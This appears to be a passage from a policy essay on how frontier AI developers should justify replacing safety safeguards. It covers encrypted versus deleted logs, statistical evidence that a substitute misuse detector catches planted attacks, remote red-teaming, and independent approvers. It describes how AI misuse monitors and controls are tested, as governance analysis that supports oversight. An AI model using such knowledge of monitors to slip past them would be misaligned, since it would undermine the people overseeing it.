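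The permanent design also protects confidentiality less well, because encrypted text is safe only while the keys are, whereas deleted text can't leak. Ziosi and colleagues describe how safety engineers usually rank protective measures, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and then instructions to users. The new system therefore replaces deletion, a measure of the first kind, with encryption, a measure of the second. That may well be worthwhile for the sake of detection, but the public notice should list the weaker protection among the drawbacks.

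Anthropic's August risk report had called the stored logs essential, so the interim offer looks like a change that the next report, due by about the end of February 2027, should cover. That report may explain how Anthropic weighed the gap, but for many customers the gap will have ended months earlier.

### The burden, the evidence and the approvers

A developer could object that the procedure adds work just when it is testing a new model and preparing to release it. The amount of extra work depends on how many safeguards need more than a line in the record. In the family of NIST controls where one software list replaced another, only one control in 11 changed in this way. If a framework had 110 safeguards and the same share needed replacing, the developer would have to prepare ten full cases. That is a lot of work, but the developer could do much of it before the model reaches the new tier,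 especially for measures that take years to change, such as buildings.

Staff may fill in the forms without thinking. A short record of one real weakness is more useful than a long one in which they judge every substitute equivalent. Delay can also do harm if a bad safeguard stays in place while people argue about its replacement. Stopping the affected activity limits that harm, but it is expensive, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to call the case an emergency and go ahead.

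Evidence that a substitute is equivalent will often be weak. Suppose the old method of detecting misuse catches 90% of planted attacks, and a developer wants to show that the new one is at most 5 percentage points worse. If the two are equally good, the developer needs roughly 450 planted attacks for each method to have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual level of confidence. Running both systems side by side, as step 4 requires, should reduce the number, because the developer can try the same attacks on both.

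AI could generate hundreds of test attacks for a log monitor fairly cheaply, though real attackers may still try something the tests didn't include. Other safeguards can hardly be tested this way. For example, nobody knows how many flaws a new model has, so nobody can say what share outside testers have missed.

A developer could get some evidence by having one team test a less dangerous model remotely and another test it on site, then comparing their findings. The result might not fully apply to the strongest model, but it would show whether escorts and shared terminals were a minor nuisance or made serious testing impossible. If this comparison isn't practical, the approver should assume that the substitute is somewhat worse and ask whether the change is still worthwhile.

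The shortage of independent approvers is probably the most serious objection. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors, and none of the twelve had committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic calls outside review of its risk reports an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them, for instance by committing in advance to work with them.

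G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, already commits to a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Auditors would need more technical help to judge whether one safeguard is as good as another, which is harder than checking compliance. In the long run, Anthropic would like third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, possibly under national regulation. A regulator could also require the same procedure of every developer, which would reduce the commercial disadvantage of waiting.

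Until there are more reviewers, a developer could reserve outside approval for replacements that affect catastrophic risks and let its board approve the rest. If no suitable outside reviewer is available, it should keep the old safeguard. If that safeguard is too harmful to keep, the developer should delay the activity that needs it, even if this means releasing or using the model later.
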